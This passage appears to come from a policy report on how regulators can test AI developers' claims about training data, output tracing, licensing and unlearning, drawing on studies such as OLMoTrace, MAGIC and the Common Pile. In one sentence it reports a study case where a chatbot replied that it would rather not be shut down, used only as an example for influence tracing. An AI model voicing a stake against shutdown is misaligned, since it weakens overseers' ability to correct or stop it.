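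The test's main weakness is that it can miss a work that was used in training. A marker that appears once may leave no detectable trace, as the Hubble results suggest. The newspaper could repeat one marker across many pages, or give each article its own marker and pool the results. With 200 articles and 1,000 candidate strings for each, about 20 markers should rank in the top 100 of their candidates by chance. The probability of 40 or more doing so by chance is less than 1 in 50,000, so the pooled result could be convincing even if no single article's result was.

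Markers can't help with works already in circulation without them. A developer's cleaning software may also strip out hidden text and keep the rest of the work, so failing to detect a marker doesn't show that the work was left out of training. The tester also needs the model's token probabilities, or enough queries to estimate them.

To test an opt-out, the newspaper could switch to a new marker on the day the opt-out takes effect. If the new marker later ranks first, text published after that date probably reached the training data, though it may have come through another site that copied the page along with its hidden code.

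Zhang and colleagues also endorse watermarking, in which software subtly steers a text toward words from a randomly chosen list. They report that testers can detect training on watermarked text when it makes up as little as 5% of the training data. That is a large share for one publisher to supply to a large model, and few novelists would want software adjusting their word choice.

### Using the order of the training data

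Models tend to remember recent training text better than earlier text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model derives from another's training run. The method scores a large sample of passages from that run with the model in question and checks whether passages that came later in training get higher probabilities.

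If the developer shuffled the data at random, a passage's position is unrelated to its content. For a model independent of that training run, position and probability should therefore correlate only by chance, which lets the researchers calculate an exact p-value. The correlations they found were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but with up to a million passages, even correlations this small can be very strong evidence that a model is not independent of the run.

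The test revealed an apparent error in the documentation of a public model that researchers commonly use to study how training works. The developers say they trained this Pythia model, which has 2.8 billion weights, on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it was trained on the original version instead.

A regulator could use the same method to check whether a training log belongs to the model that a company is selling. The researchers suggest that the company could reveal only part of the training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. But a match wouldn't show that the log is complete, and the test isn't designed to detect a single novel. A dishonest company could also score how well the model remembers each passage, then write a log that puts the best-remembered ones at the end. To rule that out, the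 company would have to deposit the log, or a digital fingerprint of it, before training finished.

### Searching the training set

Searching the training data is the most direct test, and the only one here that can properly support a claim that a developer did not use a work. Software can index a very large dataset and look up any phrase in it. Shi and colleagues did this with the full training data of each OLMo 2 model.

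Someone still has to decide what counts as a match. Shi and colleagues treated a text as a non-member if less than 20% of its short word sequences appeared in the training data. The texts below this threshold still had an average overlap of about 5%, and for two sources, including arXiv papers, no candidate fell below it. Anyone searching for a novel should therefore report how much of it they found and in what form, since a few quotations in reviews are different from a complete chapter. Searching for exact phrases can also miss translations and paraphrases.

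| Method | What the tester needs | Can it show that the developer used a work? | Can it show that the developer did not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Token probabilities and comparable non-members | Only weakly, for ordinary text | No |
| Planted markers | A random marker in the text before collection, and token probabilities | Yes, with a known error rate, though the text may have come from a copy | No |
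| Order of the training data | The training order, and token probabilities | Not for a single work, but it can link a model to a training log | No |
| Search | The complete training data | Yes | Yes, if the data is complete and the search covers near-copies |

The search is reliable only if the dataset that the developer provides covers every stage of training, including later fine-tuning, and is the data that the developer actually used. An order test can help check whether the developer used that data.

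### What public summaries reveal

Most rightsholders can't search a commercial developer's training data, but they may be able to read a summary of it. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary for AI systems they offer to the public there, with a few exemptions. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that the law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. The law remains in force while xAI, the developer of Grok, challenges it in court.

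The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, and it allows developers to give dataset sizes as ranges or estimates. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. An illustrator can't tell from categories like these whether a particular drawing was included.

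Summaries can still contradict a broad claim. If a company told a regulator that it trained a model only on licensed data, but its summary for that model listed unlicensed material from the public internet, one statement would be wrong. The data collection dates in a summary can also rule out a work first published after collection ended. If a summary names a public dataset, a rightsholder can search it for the work, although finding the work there wouldn't show that the developer kept it after filtering.

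A regulator can't use a summary to confirm that a developer honored an opt-out or left out a particular novel. The regulator would need the training data itself, or at least records of which pages the developer collected, when it collected them and which it removed before training.

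## Testing claims that outputs cannot be traced to training data

A search of the training data can show that a developer used a song, but not that the song affected a particular output. Claims that outputs are untraceable are about this effect, and payments to songwriters and other rightsholders may depend on those claims.

Developers aren't alone in making the claim. Brando (2025), in *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing for the European Parliament, wrote that current models offer "no reliable mechanism to quantify or trace this influence", meaning the influence of training examples on an output. Whether that is true depends on which of these questions someone is asking:

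- Does the output match a text in the training data?
- Would the output have been different if the developer had left an item out?
- How should credit or payment be divided among the items?

*Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025) uses "attribution" in another sense, to mean connecting an output both to the training data and to the people who had the model generate it. Watermarks and similar markings can help show which model produced a text, but they don't show what the model learned from, so citing them doesn't address any of the three questions.

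### Finding matching text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, presented a tool that compares a model's response with the model's entire training data. For the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data from the later stages of training. It works as follows:

1. In advance, software sorts every position in the training data by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words.
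2. For each position in the response, the tool looks up where the rest of the response would fall in that order. The longest match has to be one of the two neighboring entries, so a single lookup finds it.
3. The tool keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest tokens. For a response of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how relevant their wording is to the whole conversation.

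In the team's speed test, responses averaged 458 tokens, and tracing one took about 4.5 seconds. The machine had ordinary processors, no graphics processors, and 40 terabytes of fast disks. OLMoTrace therefore disproves the claim that nobody can match outputs to trillions of tokens of training data. OpenAI has told a court that comparing every output with hundreds of billions of words isn't feasible. That may be right for screening every response as ChatGPT writes it, but it doesn't justify refusing to check a few thousand disputed outputs.

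However, a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase there or from another page, or it may have put five common words together. In another example, the matching text was a calculation with the answer 210, which a model could also work out without copying it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents that the tool finds as causes of the response. The results also aren't a complete list of sources, because the tool picks ten documents at random when a phrase appears in more than ten.

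Long matches are much better evidence that the model learned the words in training, although they can't show which copy it learned them from.

Training data can also influence an output that doesn't match it word for word. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming variables and functions, which broke up the matching text. OLMoTrace still did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens the true source no longer ranked first, and another method was far better at finding it. Paraphrasing or translating text would presumably also prevent exact matches.

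As a claim about matching, Brando's sentence is true only in the literal sense that the model contains no record of its sources. Anyone who has the training data can use a separate tool to find matching text, and one such tool, OLMoTrace, came out three months before the briefing.

### Removing an item and training again

The direct way to find out whether a training item affected an output is to retrain the model without that item, then compare the probability of generating the output under each model. Probability is the best measure to compare because most services add randomness when they generate text.

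Suppose a very simple model consists of one number, the mean of its training data. If it is trained on 2, 4, 6 and 12, the model is 6. If it is trained without the 12, the model is 4, so removing the 12 lowers the result by 2.

Retraining a language model to test every item in its training data would take billions of training runs. Even limited checks take a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for retraining checks, or nearly eight months on a single graphics processor. The Hubble researchers avoided the problem by deciding before training which passages to insert and how often. That works for a few thousand chosen items, but it can't be done for a finished commercial model.

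### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates what removing an item would do, using only the finished model. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s. It asks how the model would respond if an item counted very slightly less in training, and then assumes that removing the item altogether would have the same effect, scaled up:

change in f ≈ −ε × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

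- θ is the list of the model's weights after training.
- f is the quantity of interest, such as the logarithm of an output's generation probability.
- z is the training item.
- L(z, θ) is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts z.
- ∇L and ∇f are gradients. They list how much L and f would change with a small increase in each weight.
- ᵀ means that the two lists on either side are multiplied entry by entry and added up, after H⁻¹ has adjusted one of them.
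- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves upward as the weights move away from their trained values. H⁻¹ is its inverse, so the weights move further in directions where the curve is flat.
- ε is the change in how much the item counts. For removing one of N items, it is −1/N.

For the mean, the only weight is the mean itself, and f can be that same number, so ∇f is 1. If the loss is half the squared distance between the item and the mean, H is also 1. For the 12, the gradient of the loss is 6 − 12 = −6, and ε is −1/4:

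change ≈ −(−1/4) × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

The true change is −2. The estimate of −1.5 is too small in magnitude because it uses the curvature for all four numbers, and removing one takes away a quarter of it. Dividing −1.5 by the remaining three-quarters gives −2. With N numbers, the estimate falls short by 1/N of the true change, which would be negligible for the mean of a million numbers.

Language models cause more serious problems. The formula assumes that training found the single best set of weights, but developers stop before that point, and many different sets may be equally good. H may then have no inverse, so researchers usually alter it so that it can be inverted. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work showed these alterations change what the formula estimates, so that it no longer corresponds to removing an item and retraining. Also,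 nobody can compute H in full for a model with a billion weights, because it has a billion times a billion entries.

### Large models without a retraining check

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic research models with up to 52 billion weights, using a compact approximation of H. They still had to compute a gradient for each training passage. Doing that for all the training data would have cost as much as training the model, which was millions of dollars at the time. For most experiments, they therefore scanned a sample of at least ten million passages and used each gradient for dozens of outputs.

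Some of the results look sensible. For a chatbot's reply that it would rather not be shut down, the most influential passage for the largest model was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". The researchers found that a passage had a significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. That fits the "reversal curse", models' failure to reverse a learned fact. So the scores probably reflect something real about how models learn.

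Retraining the model to check the scores would have taken too much computing, so Grosse and colleagues checked them against a substitute. It measures how the finished weights would change in response to a passage while staying close to their current values. They acknowledge that they don't know how well this substitute captures what happens in training.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a tracing method that was applied to all of a model's training data. The model had eight billion weights, and its training data had 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. TrackStar compresses the gradient for each passage to about 65,000 numbers, and the resulting index takes up 87 terabytes.

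Researchers testing TrackStar considered retraining impractical, so they gave the finished model one more training step on a passage and measured whether a given answer became more likely. The passages TrackStar chose raised the answer's probability by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for passages chosen by keyword search. This is evidence that TrackStar finds passages that affect the model's answers when it is trained on them again. It doesn't show how the model would have answered if the passages had been missing from its original training data.

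Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact in question, so influence scores may not identify an output's source. For the model's output that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany, TrackStar's top result was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For its output that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top result was a page about a gaming and comics podcast. The orchestra listing may have helped the model learn something about how orchestras are named, but the podcast page seems to be noise.

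Sindlinger and colleagues studied this problem in a controlled experiment. They chose a property, such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", trained one model on data that included sentences with that property and another on data without them, and confirmed that the first model had learned the property from those sentences. Then they checked whether three influence methods, including TrackStar, ranked the same sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property. The models were small by current standards, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Even so, a songwriter whose song ranks highly can't assume that the model took the disputed feature from that song.

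### Accurate estimates, mostly for short training runs

Testers can properly check a method for tracing outputs to training data on smaller models. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed in *TRAK*. The tester removes a random set of training items, retrains the model and records how an output's loss changes, then repeats this with other random sets. The score is the rank correlation between these changes and the ones the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the removals correctly, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

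Estimates can get a perfect score and still be the wrong size. In the example of the mean, the influence function predicts changes of +1, +0.5, 0 and −1.5 for removing 2, 4, 6 and 12. The true changes are about +1.33, +0.67, 0 and −2. The estimates are in the right order, but all except the zero are 25% too small.

TRAK simplifies the model mathematically and averages over a few trained copies. Park and colleagues reported that on image and text classifiers it could match methods that require thousands of retrained models, while using between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing time. The largest language model they used it on had 300 million weights. At a larger scale, Chang and colleagues used TRAK to search 20 million sentences for the source of a fact, and it almost never found the right one.

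MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) is much more accurate. It works backward through a recorded training run to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each item's importance would have affected the final model. In a test on the fine-tuning of Google's Gemma-2B, with 1% of the examples removed, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and the method Grosse and colleagues used did no better than chance. Accuracy falls as the removed share grows, for the same reason that the estimate for the mean was 1.5 instead of 2.

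The test removed random examples, so its results may not apply to a single rightsholder's works, even if they make up far less than 1% of the data. One author's books resemble each other, and removing them together might have effects that random removals don't reveal.

MAGIC also needs a lot of compute. In practice, analyzing one output takes three to five times as much as the training run. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed for a batch of outputs by analyzing combinations of them and estimating the individual results. They tested the approach on a language model with 92 million weights. Each pass still has to go back through the whole training run.

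*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether MAGIC works for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns most of what it knows, using small models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. It failed over a full run of 30,518 steps. The quantity that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth gave usable numbers, but they scored only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, statistically indistinguishable from chance. MAGIC scored between 0.86 and 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model.

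*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the failure. These methods approximate the effect of each training step with a straight line, and the small errors add up over later steps. The total error grows with the number of remaining steps and with the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Many earlier methods also assumed a simpler training procedure than the one developers use, and correcting this nearly doubled the agreement with retraining for GPT-2. For Llama 3.2-1B, the corrected method scored 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at the highest. The check was also easier than a full removal, because it left an item out of only one training step.

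| Method | Largest language model | Computing cost | Agreement with retraining (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, as used by Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion weights | Up to the cost of training to scan all the data, shared among dozens of outputs | Not tested at this size; no better than chance on Gemma-2B |
| TRAK | 300 million weights in the original study | A handful of trained models | No better than chance on Gemma-2B |
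| TrackStar | 8 billion weights | One gradient per training passage and an 87-terabyte index | Not tested at this size |
| Corrected method of Deng and colleagues | About 1 billion weights, fine-tuning only | Grows in proportion to the number of training steps | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| MAGIC, fine-tuning | 2 billion weights | 3 to 5 training runs per output | 0.97 |
| MAGIC, full run from scratch | 86 million weights | Several training runs | 0.17 to 0.22 |
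| MAGIC, 100 steps | 152 million weights | Several times the cost of those steps | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The methods that researchers have run on the largest models have not been checked for accuracy at that size, and the methods known to be accurate work on fine-tuning or short stretches of training. This supports Brando's sentence about removal, at least for the pretraining of a commercial model. He went too far in saying that influence functions can't scale to modern large models, since Grosse and colleagues had run them on a model with 52 billion weights two years earlier, though evidence that the results were right was still lacking.

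### Why developers can't simply look it up

A developer has the weights, the training data and the training log, and still faces three difficulties that better access doesn't remove.

The influence on a typical output is spread over a huge number of training items. Grosse and colleagues found that for a model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of the passages they scanned accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. Even if they had scanned only five million passages, 1% would be 50,000. Adding another copy of a passage to the training data rarely raised an output's estimated probability by more than about 10%. These findings fit Matthew Sag's description of the link between training works and outputs as highly attenuated, though the figures come from the same unchecked estimates. The pattern also doesn't apply to memorized passages,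 where the source may be obvious.

Duplicates can make an important text look unimportant. Suppose a poem appears on two websites and either copy is enough for the model to learn it. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so both score zero for influence, but removing both would prevent the model from learning the poem. A developer could truthfully report that a newspaper's copy of an article had no influence, because the model would have learned it from another site. To measure the influence of a work, the tester has to remove every copy and near-copy together.

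Finally, training involves chance. Developers start from random weights and shuffle the data, so two runs on the same data give different models. MAGIC avoids this by estimating how one specific model would have differed if its training data had changed but its starting weights and data order had not. This is reasonable, but the result may not apply to any other run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random starting point, the batch size or the training procedure, the rankings of the same blocks of text were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). If royalties followed such a ranking, a developer that retrained its model on identical data could owe money to a very different list of people. Averaging over many runs should give a more stable list, but each run adds to the cost.

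Results for whole categories of data were much more stable. In the same study, the researchers continued training a model with one category left out at a time. Without worked arithmetic examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Removing computer code that did the same arithmetic made little difference. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which exaggerates their importance. But a developer could run a similar experiment on a small model to estimate what news articles or song lyrics contribute as a group. Influence patterns change with model size, so the result would be at best a rough guide to a commercial model.

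### Dividing credit or payment

Even perfect measurements of influence wouldn't determine who gets paid. In the example of the mean, the effects of removing 2, 4, 6 and 12 add up to zero, so they can't serve as shares. Ignoring the signs gives shares of about 33%, 17%, 0% and 50%. Under that rule, the owner of the 6 gets nothing because it equals the mean, even though the developer used it as much as the other numbers. Someone could also object to paying the owners of the 2 and the 4, which pulled the result down.

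How much an owner can claim also depends on what else they own. Removing the 6 alone has no effect and removing the 12 alone lowers the mean by 2, but removing both lowers it by 3, so one publisher that owned both could claim more than two separate owners could together. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, deals with this by averaging an item's effect over all the combinations of other items it could join, so that the shares add up to the total. Park and colleagues note that methods of this kind require training thousands or tens of thousands of models. Choosing the Shapley value would also be a decision about fairness, which a regulator cannot settle by experiment.

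Payment doesn't have to depend on tracing. Brando suggests several options, including a royalty pool that pays for a work's inclusion in the dataset, and payments weighted by estimated influence. Of these two, only the weighted payments need influence scores, though a pool needs records of which works the developer used, and keeping them takes work. A pool might pay as much for a rarely useful song as for an important one, but music licensing already involves similar compromises. Brando also calls the lack of tracing a technical problem that is solvable in principle and rejects it as a justification for using creative works without payment, so a developer that quotes his "no reliable mechanism" sentence to argue against payment is leaving out his conclusion.

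### Commercial attribution systems

Commercial products that show sources usually don't trace outputs to training data. Services such as Perplexity search for documents and give them to the model before it writes. Their citations can show which documents the model was given, but not what it learned in training. Google's Gemini app has a feature that checks a response against Google Search and highlights similar web pages. As Liu and colleagues point out, the search results aren't the same as Gemini's training data. A publisher's articles could appear in the results even if Google had never trained on them.

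The German rights society GEMA has been developing its own system, which, according to Brando, may let rightsholders assess whether their work was used in training. Membership inference tries to answer the same question, but the answer doesn't show how much a song contributed to a particular generated tune. Brando reports that the system was still a pilot in July 2025 and that GEMA hadn't disclosed how it worked, so outsiders couldn't validate it. GEMA has sued OpenAI and the music generator Suno, so it has an interest in the results.

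A regulator who receives a proposal based on such a system can ask the vendor for a few tests:

- Add songs that the model has never seen to the catalog as matched controls. If they receive as much credit as similar songs from the training data, the system is measuring resemblance.
- Score the same catalog on two models trained on the same data with different random starting points, and compare who gets paid.
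- Remove some of the highest-scoring songs from the training data of a small model, retrain it, and check whether its outputs change more than they do after removing random songs.

The first test takes little effort, and a system that only compares finished songs would probably fail it. This is because a song from 2026 can sound like the output of a model trained in 2025, even though it can't have influenced that output.

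### What a developer can still claim

The claim "Our outputs cannot be traced to training data" is too broad to be true. A developer with a complete training set can search it for any passage that a model has output and find out whether the passage appears there word for word. A developer that says it can't do this should have to explain what it lacks that the OLMo team had.

A narrower claim is much easier to defend: "For a typical output of our model, no validated method can tell how much a particular work contributed." As of late 2026, no published retraining test seems to contradict this for a large model's pretraining. The claim is weaker for fine-tuning, where MAGIC was accurate on a model with two billion weights. A developer that fine-tunes a music model on one record label's catalog therefore can't simply cite the difficulty of tracing influence through pretraining. The claim would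 fail for pretraining too if someone predicted the effects of removing specific works from a full training run and retraining confirmed the predictions. Only a developer is likely to have the data and computing power to try this on a commercial model, but others can try it on a small open one.

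## Testing claims that a rule is impossible or too costly to follow

A developer that calls a proposed duty impossible may mean that nobody could ever comply, or only that complying would cost too much. Evidence that refutes one claim may be irrelevant to the other.

| Claim | What refutes it | What doesn't refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | One working example, however small or slow | A prediction that someone will find a way |
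| Impossible with present methods | A working example at the scale the rule covers | A demonstration on a much smaller model |
| Possible, but only with a worse model | A comparison of models that differ only in whether they follow the rule, showing no important loss | A good score from a model that also differs in size or amount of training |
| Possible, but too expensive | Prices, contracts and engineering records, compared with a stated budget | Proof that someone can do it |

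Only a few things are impossible in principle. For example, if Morris and colleagues are right about how much a model can store, no developer can make a 70-billion-weight model hold all of Llama 3's training data. A claim about present methods needs a date, because methods improve. A claim about cost has to include who would pay, because a cost that Google would hardly notice could close a startup.

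### OpenAI's statement to the House of Lords

In 2023, a House of Lords committee asked what options there were for building models "without using copyrighted data". In written evidence dated December 5, OpenAI replied that training "today's leading AI models" without copyrighted materials "would be impossible". It gave a legal reason rather than a technical one, saying that copyright covers "virtually every sort of human expression", including blog posts, forum posts, scraps of code and government documents. It added that training only on public domain books and drawings more than a century old might be "an interesting experiment" but wouldn't produce models that meet people's needs.

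The reason given is mostly correct, since copyright covers nearly everything people have written recently. Government documents are a poor example in the United States, where text written by federal employees is in the public domain, but they are a better example in Britain.

However, copyrighted work can be licensed. A blogger can keep the copyright in a post and let anyone use it, and a publisher can sell access to its archive. OpenAI named licensed data as one of its three sources and mentioned a deal with the Associated Press. A law that required permission would leave all such material available. So the sentence could be true even if leading models don't need works whose owners haven't agreed. In fairness to OpenAI, the committee had used the word "copyrighted" first.

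OpenAI's two sentences also make different claims. The first is about present methods, and the second is that the alternative would be a worse model. But in the second, OpenAI considers only very old works and leaves out modern works that their owners have licensed.

The version of the claim that matters for policy is that nobody can match the best models of December 2023 by training only on public domain works and works whose owners gave permission. A model trained only on those works that performed as well as the best models of December 2023 would refute the claim.

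### Models trained on openly licensed text

For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected about eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under an open license, which lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The 30 sources include research papers, computer code, patents, Wikipedia and British parliamentary debates. About half of the text dates from 2020 or later, so the collection is very different from the old books and drawings that OpenAI described.

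The team trained two versions of a language model called Comma, each with seven billion weights, and compared them with models of similar size on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Model | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comma, first version | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 54.5 |
| Comma, second version | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
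| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

Comma is a working example that refutes the claim that a developer needs unlicensed text to train a generally useful language model. Its first version did about as well as Llama 1 7B across eleven tests. Its small overall lead comes from the two coding tests; on the other nine, Comma averages 58.9 and Llama averages 59.9.

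Comma's results don't refute the claim about leading models. Llama 1 7B was far weaker than GPT-4, the leading model when OpenAI wrote to the Lords. Qwen3 8B, a model from the same period as Comma, was also well ahead, scoring 77.0 on MMLU compared with 42.4 for the first Comma. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25. But Qwen3 had 36 times as much training, so this gap doesn't show that licensing was the problem either.

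Comma isn't a counterexample to OpenAI's exact words, because much of its training data, the Common Pile, is copyrighted. The developers could use that material because its owners had licensed it.

The best argument on OpenAI's side is about quantity. After filtering, the Common Pile shrinks to about 1,838 gigabytes. At the team's ratio of roughly four bytes per token, that is:

1,838 billion bytes ÷ 4 ≈ 460 billion tokens

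Qwen3's training used about 78 times as many tokens. Kandpal and colleagues repeated many of their sources six times to reach one trillion tokens, and some up to 16 times to reach two trillion. The shortage is worse in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the largest openly licensed collection of German text, which has about 155 billion tokens. But these collections contain only material that owners give away, and a company can also buy licenses.

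For images, Kandpal and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, a collection of about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licenses, meant for training image generators. Its size refutes the claim that hardly any openly licensed images are available for training. Testing whether it leads to worse pictures requires comparing a model trained on it with a similar model trained on unlicensed images.

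An opponent can also question whether the data is validly licensed. People sometimes repost a copyrighted work under an open license they had no right to grant, a practice known as license laundering. Kandpal and colleagues left out several sources for this reason and concede that some mislabeled works may remain. If someone finds a few, the fair response is to remove them, retrain a small model and see whether the scores change.

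### The same training on different data

To find out how much requiring an open license reduces quality, researchers have to keep everything else the same. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) did this with nine datasets in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. These are some of their results for models with 1.7 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Dataset | Licensing | Average score on 11 tests |
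|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mixed or unspecified | 0.57 |
| MixtureVitae | Mostly permissive, with some riskier additions | 0.56 |
| Comma's dataset | Public domain and open licenses | 0.50 |
| Common Corpus, English part | Permissive | 0.47 |

Comma's dataset is seven points behind FineWeb-Edu with the same amount of training. This supports the claim that following the rule leads to a worse model, at least with the openly licensed collections that exist now. Gaps between datasets also tended to widen as the models got larger.

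MixtureVitae appears to close the gap almost entirely because of two tests that reward training on instructions and reasoning exercises. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu leads by 0.64 to 0.59. MixtureVitae also isn't limited to works whose owners gave permission. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) explain in *MixtureVitae* that they included government web pages on a fair-use argument, and a lot of text written or rephrased by AI models. Kandpal and colleagues avoided AI-written text because nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed works can produce text that others may freely license.

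Several people worked on both MixtureVitae and the comparison, so they were testing their own dataset. Even so, the comparison is the more cautious of the two papers. Nguyen and colleagues had reported that MixtureVitae beat FineWeb-Edu on a slightly different set of tests.

These results don't establish what would happen with a leading model. MixtureVitae ranked eighth of the nine datasets for the smallest models and fourth for the largest, so even the ranking can change with model size.

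### Paying for data

GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, may be the most ambitious permission-based project of 2026. The Dutch government gave it 13.5 million euros, according to CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026). *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the public part of the model's training data, which has about 520 billion tokens, including 36 billion from new Dutch collections. Dutch publishers also provided archives from more than 30 news titles, according to *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), an announcement by TNO, the research institute behind the model.

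The evidence on GPT-NL's quality is limited and comes from people with a stake in the answer. Its research manager called early benchmark results encouraging in Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). Critics argue in Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* that news archives and public records can't replace the variety of the open web. A follow-up, Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, concludes that benchmarks so far suggest the model can't compete, and favors a levy on AI companies' revenue instead. Even a poor result wouldn't show that licensing was to blame, because GPT-NL's budget is tiny compared with the leading developers' budgets.

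GPT-NL shows that a developer can get a large collection of news without paying for it in advance. The publishers receive half of the model's license revenue, so they carry much of the risk that it won't sell. In December 2025, Norway's government, through the National Library of Norway, reached an agreement that lets developers train public Norwegian models on copyrighted newspapers and magazines.

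These deals show that publishers can license their work collectively. But they cover only the press of two small countries, so they don't refute Meta's claim that no market could license all the data its models need.

### Listing the sources

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a dispute over whether developers could list what they trained on. Developers said listing every work would be difficult and costly, especially for small companies. Many people in the creative industries replied that it would only mean keeping a record. The report's account of the dispute over costs gives no figures from either side, and the two sides were partly talking about different lists.

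A list of web addresses is cheap to store. As an illustration:

10 billion addresses × 100 bytes = 1 terabyte

Adding eight bytes for the date and 32 for a digital fingerprint of the text brings the total to 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Crawling software needs the address to download a page. It is harder to keep each address attached to its text through filtering and the removal of duplicates, so that the list shows what the developer used and not just what it collected. For an old dataset, that may be impossible if nobody kept the records. But OLMo 2's developers have published the training data itself, which is a much bigger disclosure than a list of addresses.

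Identifying who owns each work is much harder. A single news page may contain an article by a freelancer, an agency's photograph, a quoted poem and comments from readers. Developers told the government that rights overlap in this way and that reliable records of ownership often don't exist.

Two research teams that want licensing to work, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its difficulties, have run into the same problem. When Kandpal and colleagues searched web pages for Creative Commons notices, they found many pages where the license might cover only one picture, so they checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand. van Oort and colleagues warn that a notice at the bottom of a page may apply only to its icons. They also report that no readily available crawling tool can recognize every kind of machine-readable opt-out with an acceptable error rate.

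A developer that says it can't name the owner of every work is probably right, but that isn't a reason to withhold the web addresses the works came from. Rightsholders may not need the developer to identify them. A newspaper, for example, can search a list of addresses for its own website. This would miss copies of its articles on other sites, which can only be found by searching the text. Some respondents therefore proposed a public list of sources, with details of individual works available on request.

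Developers also argued that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. That may be a reason not to publish the list, but it isn't evidence that they can't make one. A regulator could ask to see it in confidence.

### Removing a work from a trained model

Developers have a better case when they say they can't remove a work from a trained model. They could in principle retrain the model without the work, but for a large model that means repeating a very expensive training run because of one complaint. Leaving the work out of the next model is much cheaper, but it does nothing about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

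In machine unlearning, the developer tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on the work. A simple version runs training in reverse on the work's passages, making each correct next token less likely, while ordinary training on other text helps preserve the model's other abilities. *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of copyright defenses, cites research on selective unlearning and on training models to reproduce less text word for word.

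A regulator has to decide whether "removing the novel" from a model means removing the influence of one copy or removing the novel's words, whatever source the model learned them from. Removing one copy's influence may change very little, because a model retrained without the publisher's copy could still learn famous lines from reviews and much of the rest from pirated copies. If the developer has to remove the words themselves, the model could also lose quotations that it would have learned without that copy.

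Developers also cannot reliably tell which weights to change, because nobody has validated a method for tracing influence through the pretraining of a large model.

An adjustment may also hide text without removing it. After Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B to follow instructions, testers could recover far less book text from it, but fine-tuning brought much of the text back. Meta wasn't trying to make the model unlearn the text, but someone who tested only its outputs after that training could have concluded that most of the text was gone.

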